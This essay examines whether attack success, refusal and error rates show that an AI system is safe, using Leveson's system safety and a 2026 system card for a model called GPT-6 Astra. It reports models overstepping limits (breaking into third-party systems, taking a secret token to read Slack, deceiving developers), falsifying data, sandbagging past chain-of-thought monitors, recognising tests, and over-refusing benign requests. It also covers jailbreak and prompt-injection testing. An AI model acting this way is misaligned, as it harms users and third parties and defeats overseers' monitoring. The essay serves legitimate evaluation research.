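# Failure rates as safety claims: attack success, refusal and error rates in AI evaluation and release decisions

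## How does a reliable system differ from a safe one?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as training the model to decline certain requests, a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs, or limits on who gets access. Many of the figures in a system card are failure rates. Some come from tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to withhold. Others come from tests of prompt injection, in which testers hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, to redirect the agent against its user's wishes. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, under a stated attack method and number of attempts. The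 refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines to fulfil.

Developers cite these rates when they say that a model is safe enough to release. The question of whether a low failure rate is evidence of safety is much older than AI. System safety, an engineering discipline, treats safety as a property of a whole system, secured by finding and controlling hazards. Its practitioners have long warned against inferring safety from a failure rate. The best-known of them, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, explained the difference between reliability and safety in her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) and built a theory of accidents on that difference in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016).

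### Reliability and failure

*Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that a system or system element performs its intended function under stated conditions, without failure, for a given period. If T is the time of the first failure, the reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t), provided the stated conditions hold. For a part that fails at a constant rate λ, R(t) = e^(−λt), so a pump that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a 90 per cent chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without failing. For equipment that mostly sits idle until needed, engineers prefer the probability of failure on demand, which is roughly the form of a failure rate counted over test prompts.

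*Engineering a Safer World* defines a failure as the non-performance of an intended function, and the requirements determine what that function is. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance, so they are still reliable even though the cars crashed. If nobody has specified or even assumed a requirement, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable.

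The stated conditions matter just as much. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows from software engineering the idea that a program's reliability can vary greatly between users. For example, a program that crashes only on very long files will never crash for someone who doesn't open such files.

### Loss, hazard and safety

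Reliability starts from a specification, while safety starts from the outcomes that the people concerned will not accept, which engineers call losses. These include death and injury, but system safety has always counted others, such as wrecked equipment, pollution and a failed mission. For a spacecraft meant to study an icy moon, one list of unacceptable losses included killing any life there with microbes from Earth, and also the possibility that a later mission would find those microbes and mistake them for native life. People have to decide what belongs on such a list, because testing cannot supply it.

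A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the conditions around it are unfavourable. Leveson's account of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows that the same hazard can lead to a loss on one occasion and not on another. The ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water across an undivided car deck and capsized, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open too, and arrived without incident. The accident report speculated that at a lower speed and in deeper water, people on the *Herald*'s car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

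Leveson deliberately defines "hazard" narrowly. In air traffic control, for example, the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation, a state the system should never be in and that a designer can work to exclude. If a hazard were anything that could lead to an accident, every aircraft in the air would be one, and designers can do little about that. Leveson points out that the definition does not include the word "failure".

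Definitions of safety differ a little. Leveson defines it as freedom from accidents. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard for the discipline, defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, damage or environmental harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) considers a system safe when its risk, a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. The third definition is the most usable, because nobody can promise complete freedom from accidents or hazardous conditions (Leveson herself writes that nothing is absolutely safe). All three definitions concern harm, so a component that does its job badly is a safety problem only if harm can follow.

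### An accident in which nothing failed

The main example in Leveson's white paper is an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the plant's batch reactor and the flow of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which carries heat away by condensing the vapour that boils off the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm whenever sensors around the plant reported a fault.

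The accident then went as follows.

1. The computer added catalyst to the reactor.
2. It began to increase the flow of cooling water, which was still low.
3. A sensor signalled a low oil level in a gearbox.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and held all its controls where they stood, so the cooling water stayed at the low rate.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents of the reactor went into the atmosphere.

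Freezing the controls is almost always sensible, since it stops a computer from making things worse while people find out what is wrong. It was disastrous here because it happened in the short interval between adding the catalyst and supplying the cooling water. The computer and the valves all met their requirements. Low oil in a gearbox is arguably a fault, but it did not overheat the reactor. The reactor overheated because the computer carried out the specified response to low oil, and a more reliable computer would have done the same.

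*Engineering a Safer World* gives a second, similar case. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had learned that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the descent engines. Leveson calls accidents like this component interaction accidents, to distinguish them from accidents that begin with a broken part. They establish half of her thesis, that high reliability is not sufficient for safety.

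Leveson distinguishes a system's requirements, which come from its purpose, from constraints, which limit how it may achieve that purpose. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and it can do so very reliably while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. The plant as a whole is then reliable but unsafe, as long as its specification leaves out the constraint against leaks. Someone could object that the plant did fail, because keeping its contents in was surely part of its job. If the specification says "release nothing", each release does count as a failure, and the reliability figure gives some information about safety. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but people still need to know what the testers counted as a failure before they can use a failure rate as evidence of safety.

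### Failures without harm, and the stronger tank

Leveson also argues that a system can be safe without being highly reliable. Engineers routinely design fail-safe systems, which fall into a harmless state when a part breaks. Such a system may break down every week without hurting anyone. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition, but in many recorded cases operators prevented an accident this way because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. Following the procedures contributed to the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Leveson adds that operators who deviate from procedure are praised when it works and punished for unreliability when it doesn't.

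Reliability and safety can also conflict. In her example, engineers make a pressure tank more reliable by raising the ratio of its burst pressure to its working pressure. (This is the white paper's wording; the book inverts the ratio but means the same thing.) Suppose a gas tank works at 10 bar. If its walls burst at 20 bar, the ratio is 2, and if they burst at 40 bar, it is 4. The stronger tank will rupture less often. But if it does rupture, at 40 bar, it releases more than twice the energy the weaker tank would at 20 bar, and may seriously injure or kill people who would have escaped serious harm from the weaker tank.

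Thicker walls can still reduce expected harm, for example if they make a rupture ten times rarer and each rupture only twice as bad, which cuts expected harm by four fifths. Leveson claims only that the stronger tank *may* do more damage, and that a reliability figure can't show whether it does, because it counts ruptures without regard to their size. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on engineering systems that contain machine learning, extends the example. A tank with a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs too high can have thin walls. It is then safer than the thick-walled tank, even though one of its parts is less reliable. The chapter likewise treats accuracy and robustness, the usual subjects when data scientists discuss safety, as forms of reliability, and says that work on them can draw attention away from what happens when the model is wrong anyway.

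### What a reliability assessment measures

Leveson writes that reliability assessment measures the probability of random failures, not of hazards or accidents. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an oil-drilling industry entry that reproduces an international standard, explains that nobody can predict an individual random failure, though the rate may well be predictable. Hardware failures from corrosion and fatigue are random in this sense, as are a tired operator's slips. A systematic failure happens every time certain conditions hold. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. The reactor program would have held the cooling water flow constant every time a fault signal arrived at that point in the batch. In Leveson's terms, this was not strictly a failure at all, because the program met its specification.

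One could still estimate the probability of the accident. Suppose, for illustration, that the reactor runs four batches a day, that in each batch the catalyst is in and the water is still low for five minutes, and that one low-oil signal a year arrives at a random moment. The dangerous periods fill 20 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, about 1.4 per cent, so the reactor would overheat about once in 72 years. This calculation assumes that the computer and the valves never fail (a reliability of exactly 1), so all of the risk comes from timing.

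But an analyst can only do the calculation after somebody has noticed the interaction, and Leveson argues that an engineer who had noticed it would have skipped the calculation and changed the design so that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve. This seems right for the reactor, where the fix was easy. It has less force where nobody knows how to remove a weakness, and people who must live with it want to know how often it will cause a failure. The worry about coverage still applies in those cases, because a reliability assessment includes only the events that someone thought to include, and the reactor accident was not among them.

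An average can also hide differences in risk between locations. The probability that a bird strike causes an aircraft accident is much higher at Midway Island than at most other places, so a figure that is correct for aviation in general can badly understate the risk for people who fly from there.

Safety engineering still uses probability. The Department of Defense standard defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will occur, and generally gives preference to representative data on frequency over verbal judgement where such data exist. However, this is the probability of the mishap, and the failure rate of a part is at most one factor in it.

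### Where system safety came from

Engineers came to this view through a series of expensive accidents. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people died in them. Investigators mostly blamed the pilots. During the 1950s the Air Force was also developing intercontinental ballistic missiles, which exploded too but had no pilots to blame. According to Leveson's white paper, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during testing within 18 months of entering service. In one silo, the counterweights on the missile elevator were adequate for raising a fuelled missile for launch, but the designers had not considered that in an exercise it would have to be lowered again, still full of fuel. The drive mechanism held the missile until the last five feet, then it fell and exploded, turning the 40-foot-wide silo into a crater about 100 feet across.

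On those early projects, every designer and manager was responsible for safety, so nobody looked after the places where one person's work met another's. Repairing the deficiencies would have cost so much that the Department of Defense retired the whole weapon and hurried its successor into service. That successor, Minuteman, was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contracts. The military standard followed in 1969 and now covers the hazards of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes, a guide to American defence procurement.

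System safety treats safety as an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies system safety to AI, gives the term a modest meaning, a property that people can describe briefly for the whole system but only clumsily, if at all, for its parts. *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates this with a valve. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability by opening and closing it many thousands of times on a bench. Heat or magnetic interference can change the result, as Leveson concedes in a footnote, but the basic figure means something in isolation. Bench tests can't show whether the valve is safe, because that depends on what flows through it and what is downstream. For example, the relief valve that the textbook chapter adds to the gas tank makes a thin-walled tank safe, but the one on the English reactor worked as it should and let the plant's contents escape.

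### From the part to the whole

It is a mistake to infer that a system is safe because one part of it seldom fails. Here the part is a language model, perhaps together with its filters. The system also includes the people who use the model, the tools and accounts it can reach, and whoever is supposed to notice when something goes wrong.

Several writers think the field of AI safety habitually infers safety from reliability. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Leveson's thesis to AI almost word for word, arguing that a well-performing model is not sufficient for safety and not always necessary. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticized the International AI Safety Report for concentrating on models and the reliability of their outputs. The paper grants that reliability used to be a good proxy for safety, when most accidents began with a broken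 component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complained that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think assurance requires.

Reliability engineers can fairly reply that they define their subject more broadly than Leveson does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries and found that every safety-critical field ties reliability to the consequences of failure and sets explicit probability targets for catastrophic failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) requires a reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and it counts unacceptable side effects as well as wrong answers against a system. Under a definition that broad, reliability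 and safety differ much less, but this is because someone has first worked out which consequences matter and included them in the definition of failure. Without that step, a system can meet its programmers' definition of correct behaviour and still be unsafe, as the reactor's computer was.

The reliability of one part can show that a whole system is safe, but only if losses can happen solely through failures of that part and the testers' definition of failure includes the behaviour that leads to those losses. An engineer can check both conditions for a relief valve on a tank of known gas. A 99 per cent refusal rate on a set of harmful requests is a measurement of the model, and it depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as a refusal. The rate alone doesn't show whether either condition holds.

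## Which failure rates do AI developers publish, and how do they enter release decisions?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of how developers use failure rates, because it contains dozens of them and the release was unusually difficult to justify. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cyberattack skill. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

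The card opens with seven summary claims. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust than its predecessors", "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" (the previous flagship) and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The seven also include the claim that Astra has become harder to monitor. The favourable claims rest on figures like these.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
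| Jailbreaks refused, severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Jailbreaks refused, severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Jailbreaks refused, cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| At least one successful prompt injection in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's denial | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Pressed on after a warning | 64% | 19% |
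| Unintended harmful outcomes in office tasks, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In the first four rows a higher figure is better, and in the others a lower one.

### How OpenAI obtained the figures

OpenAI's main measure for ordinary harmful requests is the safe completion rate, the share of test responses that break none of its content rules. A refusal normally counts as safe, and so does an answer that helps only with the harmless part of a request. For biology, OpenAI reports separate scores for severe requests, dual-use requests (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), and benign requests, where it checks that the model does not refuse too often.

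For the jailbreak rows, other AI models were told to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI counted how often Astra declined to give unsafe help. A harder version of the test uses attackers that read the model's answers and change tactics over several turns. In that version, the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed, so allowing more attempts can lower its score but not raise it.

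OpenAI tests both indirect prompt injection, which comes through outside material, and direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions from the system or the developer. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones, both averaged over single queries. The indirect figure had been 96.23 per cent, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The 8.5 per cent in the table comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, based on 1,810 selected attacks. This result is compatible with OpenAI's because Gray Swan used different attacks and counted 15 attempts rather than one.

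Other tests check for misbehaviour that nobody requested. In one, an automatic reviewer denies the model permission for an action partway through an office task. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer approach, and fails if it retries nearly the same action or exploits a gap in the reviewer's set-up. Astra did not try to bypass the reviewer.

OpenAI built the "honeypot" test in response to an incident earlier in 2026, in which its agents broke into a third party's systems while attempting a cyber benchmark. The test uses the hardest problems from that benchmark and adds a second, easier target in a service that is off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that service in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time and so had a strong incentive to try the easier target.

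For the last row of the table, OpenAI had each model redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, using simulated tools. An automated monitor then graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Milder flags were much more common, appearing in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks.

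### What OpenAI concedes about them

Under the card's safe completion results, OpenAI writes that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It built those tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because models had come close to perfect scores on the older, easier tests. If a model has a 3 per cent error rate on the new tests, its error rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, but nobody can work it out from the test score without knowing how often such conversations occur.

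Many of the tests also leave out the safeguards that surround the model in the product. OpenAI runs the safe completion and jailbreak tests on the model alone to check its underlying behaviour, and notes that classifiers and other measures make harmful help much harder to get in practice. The published rates therefore cover only one part of the system and are mostly worse than the product's would be.

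The available figures for Astra with its safeguards are less impressive than the best figures for the bare model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested a safeguarded version on its own set of requests. The model refused 82.9 per cent of those SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's set differs from OpenAI's, and SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model does give can vary a good deal in how risky they are. Still, a reader who had seen only the 99.8 per cent in OpenAI's own biology test would have expected a higher figure from SecureBio's.

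On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warnings about the alignment tests. In the change log, it summarizes the new text: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". By that account, zero failures in a test don't establish safety either. For instance, OpenAI says that the honeypot test, which involves two planted services in unusually hard cyber challenges, provides limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the same seven claims on a separate page, without the card's sentence referring readers to these limitations.

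Another part of the same card shows why the warning was needed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra into simulated cyber challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, writing malicious code for an unrelated open-source project and creating fake identities to deceive the project's developers. It did this in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's honeypot test had found no such behaviour. All the institute's tools and targets were simulated. Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced what Astra did.

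Low failure rates are also harder to interpret when a model shows signs of recognising a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a high reasoning setting, however, 41 per cent of Astra's samples contained references to being evaluated, and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

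OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacks in the honeypot test, for example, is 55.4 per cent in the main text of the card and 59.6 per cent in an appendix that uses a slightly updated test. The product page for Astra gives 48 per cent for what appears to be the same test. Astra's rate is zero in all three places, so the older model does worse in each, but by a different margin.

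### Comparing two models

Developers use the same kinds of failure rates to compare two models, check for regressions, show that a model passes a threshold, and assert that a product is safe. These uses need different amounts of evidence, and a change in wording can turn one into another while the number stays the same.

Most of OpenAI's favourable claims are comparisons, such as "Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". "Significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" is also a comparison, because OpenAI explains in the next sentence that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests. Comparisons are the easiest claims to support with test data, because the prompts don't need to resemble ordinary traffic as long as both models are tested on the same prompts with the same grader.

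However, the choice of prompts can bias the result. The jailbreak prompts came from attackers trying to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to do badly on them. The rise from 10.3 to 98.2 per cent in severe biology is therefore partly due to how the prompts were selected. As a precaution, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. The test with adaptive attackers is better evidence because those attackers adjust to the model they are attacking, and Astra improved on earlier models in that test too.

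A larger problem is that comparing rates leaves out how much each failure matters. If we take the cyber figures at face value, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But OpenAI rated Astra one level higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in cyberattack skill, so the help an attacker gets from a successful jailbreak of Astra is probably worth more. This is the same problem as Leveson's pressure tank, which ruptures less often but does more damage when it does. Whether the risk rose or fell depends on how much more the help is worth, which refusal rates don't measure. OpenAI clearly didn't think the improved rate was enough, because it added further safeguards for Astra and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

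### Checking for regressions

A developer also needs to know whether something that used to work has stopped working. A typical report says, "Regression testing found no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated." This means only that the model has not become materially more vulnerable to those known attacks, and a fixed list of them is the right way to test that. A drop in score can also be statistical noise. Astra scored lower on a test of hateful requests that combine text and images, but OpenAI reports that the drop was not statistically significant.

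Several other figures got worse. The share of benign biology requests that Astra answered without over-refusing fell from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent, and the share of benign requests that got through in SecureBio's test fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent. Astra's average safety score on cyber conversations from real traffic fell from 0.983 to 0.970, although its score in the more realistic of two kinds of simulated agent task rose from 0.985 to 0.997. In the coding simulation, flags for searching out credentials increased, though the total number of flags fell.

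None of these changes is alarming, but they don't fit well with OpenAI's claim in the summary that Astra made a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it got better at handling unsafe requests without getting worse at harmless ones. That may well be true of the general test set behind the claim, but it was not true of biology, where the card reports "a slight regression in overrefusals".

The clearest case of a regression check influencing a release comes from the next model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received early access on 26 October. One version it tested had the outer biological classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own training to prevent harmful answers. On a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening, that version rarely refused, whereas earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in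 the same condition. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated candidates on 6 November. The updated version refused every request on the task, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task all along, so the poor refusal rate on this benchmark came from one layer, and the full product still refused. OpenAI replaced the version anyway. That makes sense for a company that relies on several layers, because a weak inner layer stays hidden until the outer one fails. The refusal rate didn't prove that anything was safe, but it helped people find the weakness while they had time to fix it.

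### Passing a threshold

The numerical thresholds are mostly for capability. OpenAI has four tests of whether a model could help a novice with a known biological threat, each with an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do. A high score means the company must treat the model as dangerous.

| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
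| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is included because a model trained to refuse will decline some of the test questions, and a naive grader would mark those as wrong, making the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI avoids this by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on the score. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjustment covers about 16 of the 60 questions and puts Astra above the threshold, so it passes three thresholds rather than two. The same refusal therefore counts in the model's favour in a safety test and as a sign of danger in a capability test. Both treatments are reasonable, but a refusal rate means little unless its purpose is stated.

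Even these thresholds don't determine the decision on their own. OpenAI calls them indicative, thinks two of the four tests may have become too easy to be informative, and describes its conclusion as a precaution. For the higher level, which concerns experts designing new threats, it set preliminary thresholds for new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says more than once that setting them is difficult. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is a description of what the model can do rather than a single score. OpenAI's staff used benchmarks and supervised trials to decide that Astra met it. In one trial, the model broke into a widely used browser.

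Thresholds for safeguards are harder to find. OpenAI says it tests whether the bare model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but the card gives no number for that bar. The closest thing to a pass mark is in the jailbreak testing by four private companies. A jailbreak counted as severe if it unlocked enough prohibited uses without weakening the model's abilities, and none of the companies found one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations and continued to test them.

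### Asserting that a product is safe

Outright assertions of safety are rarer than the tone of the summary suggests, and OpenAI words them carefully. The main one appears in *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the release: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This claim is stated as a belief and covers all the safeguards together, including monitoring and restricted access. The evidence that follows includes the 91.5 per cent refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks and the honeypot result. Both concern the model without its production safeguards, so they support only one part of the claim.

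On the product page, OpenAI goes further and tells customers that they can trust Astra's judgement more than before when they hand over tasks. It offers the honeypot result as one way of checking this. That test is an odd basis for the claim, because it measured behaviour in extremely hard hacking challenges, and most customers will want help with email and spreadsheets. In tests that resemble office work, Astra still carried out unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of cases at its default settings. That is better than Sol's 7.4 per cent, and OpenAI designed the cases to be traps, but a customer deciding whether to give an agent a credit card would learn more from this rate than from the honeypot result of zero.

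In the card's discussion of monitoring, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. It then says that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, results "which make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". This comparison justifies release only if Sol, the older model, was acceptable and nothing else has changed for the worse, but OpenAI had just reported that the chain of thought has become less revealing.

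OpenAI argued differently for "dots", the always-on agents built on Astra that it launched at the end of September. A dot reads its owner's incoming mail and acts on it, so prompt injection is an obvious danger. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks when an automated attacker sent 16,600 malicious emails over 100 test runs, or when it then let the attacker refine single emails over 2,638 attempts. Human testers, however, found weaknesses. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its owner for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, but it acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. It wrote that "we believe deployment is appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them", because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive owner or advanced techniques.

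One can doubt that conclusion, since determined attackers do prepare and some owners are permissive. But it is the right kind of argument because it is based on the conditions that must all be met for an attack to succeed, and someone who disagrees can dispute them one at a time. It also does not depend on the two zeros, which human testers had already shown to be incomplete.

### Who decides

OpenAI makes release decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Staff assess whether a model reaches the High or Critical level in each area. They identify who might use it to cause harm, what the harm would be, and how it would happen, then choose safeguards and test them. The results go into an internal Safeguards Report, parts of which stay secret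 because they would help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also makes such decisions before a model's public release. The headings of its *Managing frontier AI risk* are ordered by stage, from research, where the company contains a model in sandboxes, to internal use and then external deployment. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. After the break-in during testing, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

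Rates enter this process at the start, as capability scores, and at the end, as test results for safeguards. In between, people have to decide what the rates mean for a particular threat. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. For cyberattacks, it worries that someone could assemble an attack from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. A monitor could then have an error rate of zero on individual requests and still miss the attack.

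OpenAI makes the decision by judgement, not by applying a formula to the results. The card doesn't give an attack success rate at which OpenAI would have held Astra back, though the internal report may. When OpenAI placed two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, below the Critical level for cyberattacks, it said that the advisory group had relied on "the totality of the evidence". Such judgement is unavoidable when the evidence is so mixed, but it means that an outsider can't reconstruct the decision even with every published rate.

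The layout of the cards has begun to reflect how the release decision works. The September card put most of the jailbreak rates in their own chapter, far from the one on severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, puts the Preparedness assessment near the front. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) that follows the card's numbering, lists jailbreak robustness among the safeguards inside that assessment. The November card also adds a threat model for AI self-improvement. Putting a rate next to the threat it is supposed to address makes gaps in the argument easier to spot, though it doesn't guarantee that the argument is sound.

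Other companies publish similar documents in varying detail. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called an earlier OpenAI card a light read and said that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's leave out. Anthropic makes its release decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the third version of that policy, it also publishes risk reports, which are meant to combine capabilities, threats and safeguards into one assessment of the risk its models pose. A refusal rate can serve as evidence in such a report, but the overall assessment is still a judgement. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, with its own list of critical capability levels.

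The hardest judgement in the Astra release was about two opposing trends. Astra misbehaved less often than Sol in most tests, but it was better at hiding misbehaviour when testers told it to. When they asked it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge without being caught, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected this less than 11 per cent of the time, whereas the same monitor had detected it in Sol nearly every time. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions did far better in most of the sabotage tests, but OpenAI concedes that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably.

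OpenAI had no common measure for comparing a lower rate of misbehaviour with a lower chance of noticing it. It treated the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and went ahead with the release. It has said it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that alignment carries over to new situations, but it has not specified the limit.

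## What do attack success rates and refusal rates measure?

On requests connected with severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol responds safely 94.3 per cent of the time in one test and refuses only 10.3 per cent of the time in another. Neither published figure is a mistake, but a reader has to know what each test contained to understand its result.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, describe a general way to work this out. They took it from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure concepts whose meaning people dispute.

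### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent of those on the standard one. The claim that the new treatment is better is about patients outside the trial, and it assumes that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, readers would reject the comparison, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues think that people who test AI models make similarly mismatched comparisons quite often.

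An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of a probability that is supposed to hold beyond the prompts in the test. Four choices fix which probability it is:

- The goals, meaning the harmful things an attacker wants and how common each one is. Testers represent these with a finite list of requests.
- The conditions, meaning what the attacker knows and can do, and how the model is set up.
- The success criterion, meaning which responses count as harmful. In practice a judge applies it, and the judge may be a person, another AI model or a simple text-matching program.
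- The aggregation, meaning how the results of several attempts at one goal turn into a single success or failure.

Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each test measures its probability accurately, which it calls measurement validity. Confidence intervals don't help much with either condition because they mostly reflect random variation from sampling. If a tester defined a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" (the paper's example), the resulting rate could be very precise without measuring harm.

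Scores on the same benchmark can come from different attack methods and judges. HarmBench is a well-known set of harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original version applies 16 attack methods to each request and uses one classifier as the judge, while a Stanford leaderboard gives models the requests directly and uses a different classifier. Two developers could truthfully report a HarmBench score even if one measured resistance to attack and the other measured responses to plain requests.

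An attack success rate usually measures the share of goals that attackers achieve, and testers may allow from one to several hundred attempts at each goal. The name is confusing because it suggests the share of attempts that succeed.

### Choosing the requests

The two figures for Sol differ mainly because the requests were different. For the 94.3 per cent, OpenAI drew prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and real traffic. The 10.3 per cent comes from the jailbreak prompts aimed at earlier GPT models. The 95 per cent confidence interval on the lower figure runs from 7.4 to 13.5 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap. Sol usually handles a dangerous biology request safely, but usually fails to when the request is part of a jailbreak written for similar models.

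How well each figure describes Sol in use depends on the share of harmful requests that arrive as attacks of this kind. If 1 per cent do and the rest resemble the first test, Sol responds safely to 93.5 per cent overall. If 10 per cent do, the figure is 85.9 per cent, and if half do, it is 52.3 per cent. These figures are for the model without the product's outer safeguards. Neither test measures this share, and it can change quickly, because an attacker who finds that plain requests don't work can switch entirely to attacks, and then only the lower figure applies to them.

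The proportion matters much less for Astra, which scored 99.8 per cent on the first test and 98.2 per cent on the second. The smaller GPT-6 Sol, a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored 99.8 per cent on the first test but refused only 81.3 per cent of the attacks in the second. The two models would have seemed equally safe on the first test alone.

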